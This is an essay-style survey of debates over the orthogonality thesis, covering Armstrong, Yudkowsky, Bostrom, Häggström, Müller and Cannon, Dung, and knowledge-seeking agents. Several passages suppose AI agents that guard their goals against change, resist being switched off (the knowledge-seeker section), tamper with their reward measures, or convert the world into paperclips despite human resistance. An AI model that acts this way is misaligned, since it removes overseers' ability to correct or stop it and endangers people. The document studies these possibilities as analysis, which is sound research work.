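Armstrong tries to argue from ideal agents to real ones by imagining that an agent like AIXI, which couldn't itself exist, has some goal G and tries to design an AI that could exist in our world and achieve G. If the agent succeeded, the AI it designed would be a possible real agent with that goal. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because anyone who thinks that no real agent could pursue G intelligently will say that the designer would fail.

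Armstrong answers by listing what denying the thesis for some goal G would imply. Neither evolution nor training with rewards could ever produce an intelligent agent with that goal. A human society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. Even a society highly motivated to achieve G itself couldn't do so. Armstrong thinks this last claim runs counter to everything we know about people. He acknowledges that all these claims follow from the denial, so they aren't separate evidence against it. But they do make the denial look rash for a goal like making paperclips, which people already know how to pursue.

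For AIs about as capable as humans, Armstrong's simplest argument is that some designs have a separate utility function, which a programmer could replace with another. Many designs don't, so he also points to the range of human goals. If we can build a human-level AI at all, we could presumably build one with any desire a person has ever had, however strange. For goals no human has had, he suggests turning instrumental goals into final ones. Someone with a gun to his head will do almost anything as well as he can, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposes an AI that contains both gunman and hostage, in which a simple part measures progress towards a goal G and threatens to erase a more intelligent part that wants to survive.

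It's debatable whether this combined AI would have G as a final goal. The intelligent part still wants only to survive, just as the hostage does. Armstrong can count G as the goal because he uses an informal behavioural test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. That test is reasonable for predicting what the AI will do, but having a goal in this sense is weaker than wanting something for its own sake. An intellectualist who claims only that understanding changes what an agent wants could therefore accept the example without changing their view.

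Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AIs, because the process that creates them might not be able to produce AIs with every goal. He distinguishes "incompleteness", the claim that there are large categories of goals we could never give a superintelligence, from "convergence", the claim that every superintelligence we could design would end up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but critics of the thesis usually have convergence in mind.

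He argues that designers who expected convergence would do everything they could to prevent it, since they would want the AI to keep the goals they gave it. Convergence implies that they would always fail, even if they understood the problem. He also asks why failed attempts to give an AI a particular goal should always produce the same few goals, when mistakes usually lead to varied results. These are good objections to convergence, but he admits that they are weaker against incompleteness.

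Armstrong's best argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world, and does so accurately. If somebody could build one, a human-level AI with goal G could ask it what each available action would lead to, then pick the action that best achieved G. Together they would act like a superintelligence with goal G. The human-level AI might not think of the best plans to ask about, but it could ask the Oracle for help with that too. Someone who denies the thesis seems to need to claim that a superintelligence can predict consequences for its own use but that nobody could get it to share its predictions. That is possible, but it needs an explanation. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build but don't prove it.

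### Does a strange goal make an agent less capable?

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a strong form of the thesis, which holds that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. This form denies that a superintelligent clip-maker, if one could exist, would have to be a strange and inefficient machine.

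If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat, build factories and study metallurgy along the way. According to the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be if we were paid. Impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are not counterexamples, because we couldn't achieve them for pay either.

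This version is useful because it could turn out to be false. Perhaps the clip-maker could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they are. If that blind spot also made it a worse scientist, an agent paid to make paperclips would outperform it, and the strong form would be wrong. According to the fuller text of Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, any special difficulty in *keeping* a goal would also count against the strong form.

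The comparison with paid workers shows that the clip-maker wouldn't lack know-how. It doesn't show that wanting paperclips for their own sake has no other drawbacks, because the paid workers have ordinary human goals. Yudkowsky would reply that choosing actions by how many paperclips they produce requires only predicting that number. The clip-maker never has to ask whether paperclips are worth making, so it doesn't need a gap in its understanding to avoid the answer.

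Arbital also includes a weaker argument, that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. If specifying a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. But by the same reasoning, some possible minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect those minds to be bad at engineering. The entry concedes this and responds that we can change an agent's preferences without affecting its predictions about physical things, whereas false arithmetic would spoil those predictions. A moral realist might accept that and still think the paperclip maker is mistaken, but the mistake wouldn't stop it from building anything.

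Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high. In a discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would be true if a clip-maker could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equal technology. Christiano thought 99% was too high even for a standard of 50% efficiency, though he would then call the thesis very likely. He suggested, for example, that systems that simply want to reproduce and gain influence might have a basic advantage. He also thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be among the goals an efficient agent couldn't have.

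### Possible, buildable, likely or stable

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often mean different claims by it, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

| Version | Claim | Main support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in logic | Some possible agent combines great intelligence with the goal | AIXI, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence |
| Buildable in practice | People able to build a superintelligence could give it the goal | Armstrong's designs |
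| Likely from actual training | The methods people really use could easily produce the goal, or many others, at a high level of intelligence | None of the arguments above |
| Stable under reflection | An agent that can examine and change its goals would keep this one | The argument that agents guard their goals |

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it allows the two to be correlated. The word "orthogonal" probably adds to the confusion by suggesting that they aren't. Bostrom himself expects some goals to be easier to produce than others. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

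*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from the thesis that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". The thesis shows only that they *might* not. That makes it reckless to rely on their emerging, but how likely they are to emerge depends on how people build and train these systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, objects that evolved intelligence is value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

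### Why agents would guard their goals

The case for stability starts from the fact that an agent must use its current goals to decide whether to change them. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that taking it would lead him to murder people, and he doesn't want anyone to be murdered. A clip-maker would similarly refuse to become a benefactor of humanity, because it would predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips, and it judges every option by the number of paperclips.

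Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it may matter more to a machine than survival. If a program can make exact copies of itself, it loses little when one copy is destroyed, as long as the others have the same goal.

One could object that the same argument would give agents a reason to keep their beliefs. Someone who thinks the sky is green will expect a future self who thinks it's blue to be mistaken, so he might refuse to change his mind. But agents don't hold on to beliefs like this, because looking at the sky and believing what they see serves their goals. The clip-maker has no similar reason to make its liking for paperclips depend on anything it might observe. A moral realist could reply that insight into what is good can correct a goal, as looking at the sky corrects a belief. That might be true of an agent that already wanted to do whatever is good, but the clip-maker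 doesn't want that, so it would have no reason to let the insight change its goal.

The argument also assumes that the agent has a definite goal, knows what it is, and can foresee how a change would affect it. People often meet none of these conditions. Bostrom notes that we seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

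He lists several situations in which even a clear-headed agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- It may need others to trust it, and so adopt the goal of keeping its commitments.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is worth. An agent with detailed preferences about Martian wildlife might delete them after learning that there is almost certainly none.

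### When changing goals pays

The need for trust could have much larger effects than Bostrom's short list suggests. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, present it as a counterexample to one version of the thesis. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) They reject what they call strong orthogonality, the claim that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in *any* environment, which differs from Yudkowsky's strong form. They don't reject weak orthogonality, the claim that more or less every combination is possible in *some* environment.

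In their view, an AGI will usually want to change its utility function only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function.

Suppose the clip-maker will make 100 paperclips if Alice helps it and 20 if she doesn't. It promises her a payment that would cost it 30 paperclips. Once she has helped, it would have 70 paperclips if it paid and 100 if it cheated, so it would cheat. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so it ends up with 20. But suppose it first changes itself, in a way Alice can see, so that breaking a promise feels as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Cheating would now be worth only 100 − 50 = 50 paperclips to it, less than the 70 it would have if it paid, so it would pay. Alice therefore helps, and it ends up with 70.

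Miller and colleagues argue that the clip-maker can't always get the same benefit by keeping its old utility function and acting as the new one requires, because sometimes the benefit comes from the change itself. For example, if a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you unless your values change, acting as though they had changed won't save you.

How much an AGI would change its goal depends on its surroundings. One that is much more powerful than everybody else doesn't need to win anyone's trust and can keep its original goal. An AGI with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes. Its intelligence would partly determine which ones, because it affects how well the AGI understands game theory. In the extreme case, many AGIs have the same technology, compete for scarce resources and can't agree to limit the competition, so any AGI that is slightly less competitive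 than its neighbours dies. Each would have to keep giving up a little more of its original goal to influence the others, until the survivors had nearly the same utility function.

This refutes the claim that an agent's intelligence never affects its goals, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible, and he had already listed the need for trust as an exception to goal-content integrity. The clip-maker must also be clever enough to see the advantage of a new goal before adopting it, so its intelligence and its old goal coexist at least for a while. It adopts the new goal only for the sake of paperclips. In the extreme case, the agents become alike because the others die, not because they see that the surviving goal is good.

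The example counts more strongly against the idea that agents who guard their goals will keep them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier preprint by the same three authors, describes a paperclip-maximiser and a thumbtack-maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, both change themselves to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new values, the extra thumbtacks they would get from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. After two changes, each of which it judged worthwhile at the time, the original paperclip-maximiser wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

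It could have protected itself by making the first change on the condition that it would never change again unless another change led to more paperclips. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

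## Would a superintelligence see which goals are worth having?

A clip-maker can plan well without ever asking whether paperclips are worth making. Many people find it hard to believe that a mind far cleverer than ours would fail to ask this or would miss the answer. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends this reaction in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023), arguing that something millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would then pursue pleasure.

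Spelled out, the argument from moral insight goes like this:

1. There are moral truths, including truths about which goals are worth having, and they hold whatever anyone wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. Any agent that grasps a moral truth is motivated to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would be strong enough to defeat any other.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence would pursue goals that are worth having.

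The argument needs all four premises. Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% sure that there are moral truths, but gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. If the thesis fails only when every premise holds, the implied probability of the other three together is about 59%, since 0.85 × 0.59 is about 0.5.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what would follow if Kant was right that rationality brings morality with it. If intelligence also brings rationality, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors, would be a morality explosion too. We would have less control over the later systems, because they might reject their predecessors' values as irrational, but their own values might be better. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view without being certain of it. He notes that the rationality Kant had in mind may already include morality, in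 which case a machine could be highly intelligent without being rational in that sense. He also thinks some systems can certainly keep their goals separate from their reasoning, but that it isn't obvious that every AI will, or that people do.

### Would intelligence discover moral truths?

Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to discover moral truths because reasoning is a general ability. Evolution shaped us to have children, but the reasoning it gave us also lets us see that it's irrational not to care about what happens to us on future Tuesdays. An AI able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, even though mathematical truths, like moral ones, can't be seen or touched. We can imagine a genius who is right about everything except evolution, but we wouldn't expect to meet one, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same is true of a brilliant AI devoted to making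 paperclips.

According to lukstafi's *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, the writer Joe Carlsmith finds it implausible that sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on moral truth. Mathematics shows that people can agree about things they can't observe. But the clip-maker needs correct arithmetic to make paperclips, whereas it doesn't need correct beliefs about what is good. It might still acquire those beliefs because it reasons well in general.

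In a comment on the essay, one reader compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning makes our beliefs more coherent, and so moves us towards a nearby centre. But nothing distinguishes the true centre from the others, so an agent that started in the wrong place could reason perfectly and end up with coherent but false beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can also grasp deep new truths, which may be so, but didn't explain how a reasoner could tell a new moral truth from a new moral mistake.

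In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard "education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". Some Nazis had doctorates, but he considers most of them second-rate and treats physicists like Werner Heisenberg as exceptions. He grants that a paperclip-making AI could master human moral philosophy and never use it to question its goal, but he denies that this would be trivial to bring about.

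Education can improve people without giving them new final goals. Someone who already cares about suffering may treat animals better after learning how farms keep them. As a reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog pointed out, people also do a lot of harm through stupidity, and knowledge can reduce that. To support premise 2 or 3, Aaronson would need examples of students who cared about nobody when they arrived and came to care because of what they learned. The orthogonality thesis allows for a correlation between education and kindness, even a strong one.

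### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different complaint. They think that people who expect superintelligence to endanger humanity use "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct the argument, it has two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans wouldn't be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

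The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon think the claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the claim about goals concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is only the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has. They accept both claims when read this way, but think the conclusion doesn't follow because the claims are about different kinds of intelligence.

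They then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, we would need a reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals and revise them, as people can. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, we would need a reason to think that the machine is dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to take account of things beyond the game, such as the fact that somebody could switch it off.

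Müller and Cannon argue that a much improved Go program could ask whether winning at Go matters. People who fear such a program suppose that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war.

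The general is a poor example for Müller and Cannon's purpose, because she is still trying to win the war. She has reconsidered an instrumental goal, which she can do without asking whether the war is worth winning. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that any agent pursuing a goal has to judge the value of the steps towards it, but accepts that the agent can take the final goal for granted. Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence *could* question its final goal, but they haven't shown that it would change the goal as a result.

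In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for another kind of intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since by definition it can do any thinking that we can. But he expects it to judge any new goal by its current one, as Gandhi judges the pill, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has.

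Häggström also answers the charge that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. The Go program can *consider* the claim that killing everyone would be bad, just as we can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Intelligence doesn't help anyone to *believe* the claim about the moon, because it is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim about killing everyone is also false, and a superintelligence would see that.

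This answer is too easy, because people who call killing everyone bad don't mean that it is bad for playing Go. Häggström recognises this and considers meanings of "bad" that don't depend on the program's goal, such as breaking the Ten Commandments or leaving less pleasure relative to suffering in the world. The program could then agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go. He thinks the agreement would affect what the program does only if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and that compels whoever knows it to act accordingly. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It amounts to the premises of the argument from moral insight, with the motive's existence and its strength combined in a single premise.

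Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but admits that most of his defence would fail if it were true. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip-making AI couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He now concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of that kind is possible. His answer also makes the claim impossible to test, since any change of final goal would show that the agent had had a different one all along.

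Humans do revise their goals, and Müller and Cannon treat this as evidence of what general intelligence can do. Häggström suggests that we revise them because we are confused about what we want, and try one thing after another until something suits us. He thinks the nearest human equivalent of the clip-maker is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Both explanations fit the fact that people change their goals. To choose between them, we would have to know whether a person who adopted a new goal had seen that it was better or had found out what they already wanted.

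### One resting point, or many

If an AI did revise its final goal, it might do so repeatedly. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures the result as a path through the space of all possible goals. Some paths end at a goal that the agent won't change. According to the orthogonality thesis, most goals are endpoints of this kind, while the Tall Order holds that the only one is whatever morality prescribes.

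There could also be an intermediate number of resting points, or an AI's goals might never settle. With several resting points, the goal an AI settled on would depend on where it started. Its builders couldn't give it just any lasting goal, but they could try to find out which resting points were good for us and start it near one of those.

*Value convergence through rational inquiry* describes one way different agents might come to pursue the same thing. Some goals refer to a property that the agent has yet to discover. Suppose two AIs both want to bring about whatever is most valuable, but one believes this is knowledge and the other believes it is friendship. If there is a true answer and both can find it, they will end up pursuing the same thing. Such convergence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and it doesn't help with the clip-maker, whose goal refers to paperclips.

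Even if all superintelligences settled on the same goals, those goals might not be good for us. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) points out that knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so superintelligences would try to understand the universe. They might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up their earlier goals to serve it. Nothing guarantees that this God would care about humans, and an AI we had designed to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside.

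This is speculative, but the same problem arises with a familiar moral theory. Suppose the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. As Häggström notes, Bostrom recognised that a superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains almost certainly don't. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and converting the rest of the accessible universe. So even if the argument from moral insight is sound, it would show only that a superintelligence was good, and a good superintelligence might still kill us. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and thinks we shouldn't try to prevent it from killing us if that really were for the best.

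### Agents without final goals

Müller, Cannon and Häggström disagree about whether a superintelligence would change its final goal, but they all assume it would have one. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in an online AI magazine, claims that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. On this view, rational people act from *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or sport. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, and its parts sustain and develop one another.

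The main example is research mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. Suppose a mathematician is working on a proof that is excellent partly because it will open up new problems. The essay treats it as unnatural to distinguish between valuing the proof for its own sake and valuing it as a means to later mathematics. She promotes excellent mathematics by doing excellent mathematics. Similarly, someone who cares about kindness tries to spread it, but only in kind ways. The essay's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly".

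For qualities such as kindness or honesty, the essay proposes a rule for choosing actions:

Score of an act = value of the act's own honesty + value of the honest acts expected to follow from it

Both terms have upper limits, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and a newspaper editor has the following options.

| Option | Its own honesty | Later honesty | Score |
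|---|---|---|---|
| Print everything she knows | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave out one detail to keep a source who will expose other lies | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Invent a story that would pay for decades of honest reporting | 0 | 3 | 3 |

She leaves out the detail but won't invent the story. An editor whose only goal was to maximize the number of honest reports might well invent it.

The difference between these editors is important, but both want something for its own sake, so both have final goals in the ordinary sense. The editor who follows the rule wants to be honest, and wants honesty to flourish by honest means. The rule gives each option a number, and the essay's notes concede that we can describe such agents as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. But they have no goal that consists only of an outcome, to be reached by any means. The essay also allows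 that agents who do pursue outcomes in this way may be a natural type. It therefore offers an alternative to the clip-maker without showing that a clip-maker couldn't be highly intelligent.

It does argue that practices are more *stable* than goals like the clip-maker's. Imagine a government that sets up a secret police to hunt down enemies of democracy, and increases their budget whenever they report finding one. The police may themselves become a threat to democracy. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means is less likely to create such a threat, and its successes strengthen the habits that produced them. If that is right, practices would be among the resting points in Häggström's picture.

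But a practice can be stable without being good. In some schools and armies, older members humiliate new recruits, who later do the same to the next group. This promotes cruelty by cruel means, and it can last for generations. The essay acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves. To show that intelligent agents would tend towards good practices, it would need evidence that kindness and honesty generally sustain themselves better than cruelty does.

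It is also hard to say where a practice ends. The essay asks whether an AI mathematician would still be doing mathematics if it searched the web for papers, or if it harvested the Earth for computing power. It proposes combining practices like mathematics with general ones like kindness, which would rule out the harvesting. A reader commenting on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objects that this imposes human standards on machines from outside, although, according to the theory, outside standards degrade a practice.

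### Knowing without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that critics such as Müller and Cannon have misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, without caring about doing it.

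Dung says opponents could undermine the thesis only by showing that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He discusses an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton that may come close to showing this. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to ordinary facts depend on each other, so removing one would damage the other.

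Dung replies that Railton's suggestion is about moral abilities, not goals. But "responding" to someone's pain could include being moved by it, in which case the suggestion is also about motivation. The bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from humans, who learn about other people partly by feeling with them. At most, it gives us reason to expect that intelligent systems will usually be moral, as Railton does, and the orthogonality thesis allows for that.

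*The domain of orthogonality* suggests a more direct way that ability could affect motivation. To turn the world into paperclips, an AI would have to predict how people would try to stop it. Morality influences what people do, so the AI would have to understand morality. If moral truths motivate whoever understands them, the AI would lose interest in harming us. The essay admits some exceptions, such as an AI so powerful that it doesn't matter what people do.

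But predicting people requires knowing only what they believe is right. To predict an eighteenth-century slave trader, an AI would need to know how he justified his business to himself, but it wouldn't need to know that slavery is wrong. The essay also concedes that the AI's knowledge of morality might be only implicit, and that such knowledge might not motivate it.

Dung's most important argument generously grants his opponents a strong form of motivational internalism that allows no exceptions. In a 2020 survey that he cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share holding both views could be from about 7% to 41%. Many internalists also say only that a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational,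 or that other motives can override the motivation it provides.

Dung thinks even the strong form doesn't help. He considers amoralists, who understand moral theory very well but feel no motivation to act on it. Strong internalists don't deny that an amoralist could even be a professor of ethics. They say that when she calls lying wrong, she isn't making a sincere moral judgment, because she lacks the motivation that such a judgment requires. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way wouldn't stop it.

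The writers in this dispute therefore part ways at different premises.

| | There are moral truths | Intelligence finds them | Grasping them motivates | The motive wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* | Yes, about 85% likely | Probably | Yes, if the agent is fully rational | Yes, as reflection can overcome built-in desires |
| Müller and Cannon | Seem to assume so | Expect a general intelligence to gain moral insight | Think that denying this needs an argument | Don't treat this separately |
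| Häggström | Doubts it | Calls this contested | Calls this contested | Counts this as part of the claim about motivation |
| Dung | Takes no side | Grants it for theoretical understanding | Grants it only for sincere judgments | Notes that many internalists let other motives win |

The dispute depends on the premise that any agent that grasps a moral truth is motivated to act on it. If "grasping" a moral truth means being able to state it, explain it and apply it to new cases, then a superintelligence could probably do so, but so could the amoral professor, who isn't motivated to act on it. If grasping it also means caring about it, then the premise is true by definition. But then the claim that a superintelligence would grasp moral truths assumes that intelligence would make an agent care about them, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

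A realist needs a kind of understanding that comes with intelligence and always motivates, but not merely by definition. Experience may be the best candidate. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a clip-maker that felt pleasure would realise that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips. This is plausible for the agent's own pleasure, although a machine might predict and plan well without feeling anything. It is much less plausible for anyone else's, since a torturer knows what pain is like and uses that knowledge to choose his methods.

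## What would an agent do if its only final goal were to understand?

A torturer wants to know about pain only as a means, but Spinoza's person led by reason wants to understand for its own sake. Spinoza admits that nobody is led by reason alone, so we can't observe how such a person would treat others. Computer scientists have mathematically defined something similar, a knowledge-seeking agent, whose only reward is what it learns about its environment. Orseau (2011) introduced it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as an agent that needs no teacher and aims "simply" to explore its whole world in the best possible way.

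### Surprise and information

Like AIXI, the agent gives a weight to each of many hypotheses about how its environment works, and changes the weights as it learns. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the probability that the agent gives to its next observation as

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e)

They then set out two ways to reward the agent for learning:

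Reward for surprise = −log₂ ξ(e)

Reward for information = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | What the agent observes |
| ν | One hypothesis about the environment |
| ν(e) | The probability of e if that hypothesis is true |
| w_ν | The agent's credence in the hypothesis |
| Ent(w) | The agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, −Σ_ν w_ν log₂ w_ν |

The first formula rewards the agent for seeing something it thought unlikely, and the second rewards it for becoming less uncertain about how the world works. With logarithms to base 2, both rewards are measured in bits.

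Suppose the agent can toss a coin that it knows to be fair. Heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2, so each toss gives −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit of surprise. But the agent already knows these probabilities, so it gains no information about the coin, however often it tosses it.

Now suppose that a second coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The first toss again gives 1 bit of surprise. This time it also shows the agent which coin it has, so the agent's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit of information. After that the agent knows how every toss will land, so both formulas give 0 bits.

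Most real observations contain both information and noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability, tails would prove that it is fair, but heads would only make it somewhat more likely that the coin is two-headed. On average, the surprise in an observation equals the information plus the noise.

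| Toss | Average surprise | Average information | Average noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair, any toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, first toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, later tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair or two-headed, first toss | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

An agent that wants surprise would therefore toss the fair coin forever, while one that wants information would toss the second coin once and then look for something else to study.

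The information reward for a single observation can be negative. If the agent is 90% sure that a coin is fair and 10% sure that it is two-headed, seeing heads makes it less certain, and it loses about 0.2 bits. But before the toss it expects to gain about 0.09 bits, because tails would prove the coin is fair. Since the expected gain is never below zero, the agent never has a reason to avoid evidence that might contradict its opinions.

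### What a knowledge-seeker avoids

Orseau's original agent sought surprise. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), he says the agent works only in deterministic environments, where nothing happens by chance. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information as the goal and proved that the new agent doesn't count noise as information. Aslanides and colleagues released software that includes a demonstration of this in a small simulated grid, where one tile gives random observations. The surprise-seekers get stuck on that tile, while the information-seeker ignores it and explores the rest.

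But whether something is noise depends partly on which hypotheses the agent considers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals coincide if every hypothesis is deterministic. An agent that was sure nothing happens by chance would think each toss of the fair coin revealed a little more about hidden causes. By its own standards it would be learning, so it might keep tossing the coin for a very long time.

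Orseau thinks a knowledge-seeker has an important advantage over agents that want rewards, which may tamper with whatever measures their success. Knowledge is harder to fake, because an agent that feeds itself false observations already knows what they will be and learns nothing from them. Orseau suspects, though he isn't completely sure, that no other interesting goal has this property.

It holds most clearly for an agent with a perfect memory. Someone who has forgotten the end of a detective novel can enjoy finding out again who did it, and a machine that could erase its own memory might do something similar. Erasing and relearning might serve the machine's goal if its designer wrote that goal to count each act of learning, but not if the goal counts what the machine knows at the end.

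A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing by shutting itself in a dark room, where it could predict everything perfectly but learn nothing. That would suit an agent that only wanted its predictions to come true. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It would presumably treat being switched off as such a trap, since it would learn nothing more. So it may have a reason to resist people who want to switch it off, although nobody gave it a desire to survive.

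The agent also finds out more than it needs for whatever it happens to be doing. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, AIXI eventually learns how well its own way of acting will turn out, but generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. The information-seeker eventually learns both. (Like AIXI, it is an ideal that no computer can run exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that computers could approximate policies as close to the best as we like.)

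### Is this what Spinoza had in mind?

Like Spinoza's person led by reason, the knowledge-seeking agent aims only to understand. Orseau says it never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its whole purpose.

Bits of information are a poor measure of what Spinoza meant by understanding, though. Reading a slip of paper with one of 1,024 equally likely numbers on it gives 10 bits, while finding out which of two equally likely theories of gravity is true gives only 1 bit. The theory may lead to other discoveries and so count for more in the long run, but the formula adds nothing for explaining why things fall. It leaves out the grasp of causes that Spinoza wanted, and also the importance of a truth, which Hume thought was part of why people enjoy discovering it.

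A knowledge-seeker also wouldn't enjoy contemplation as Aristotle described it. The second coin gives it nothing after the first toss, so it has no reason to dwell on a truth it already knows. If it ever learned everything, it would give every option the same score and be no different from the indifferent agent. Spinoza said that blessedness lies in having perfection, not in moving towards it, but this agent gets its reward only from moving towards it.

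More importantly for intellectualism, the agent's desire for knowledge doesn't come from anything it has learned. Aslanides and colleagues point out that, in implementation, their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the standard reward-seeking one only in their utility functions. A designer writes the utility function before the agent has observed anything. So although Orseau's agent doesn't need a teacher to give it rewards, someone still has to choose learning as its goal.

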